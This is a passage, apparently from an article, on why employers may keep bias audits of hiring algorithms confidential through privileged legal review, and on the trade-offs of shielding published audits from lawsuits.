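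But the record helps only if institutions publish their bad results, and they have more reason to hide results that would help a plaintiff. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits, which could keep the findings confidential. A court has already protected Workday's bias tests in this way. Lawmakers could shield employers from lawsuits based on the audits they publish, though *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered this protection. More employers would then probably publish, but rejected applicants would lose some of the evidence that makes publication valuable to them.
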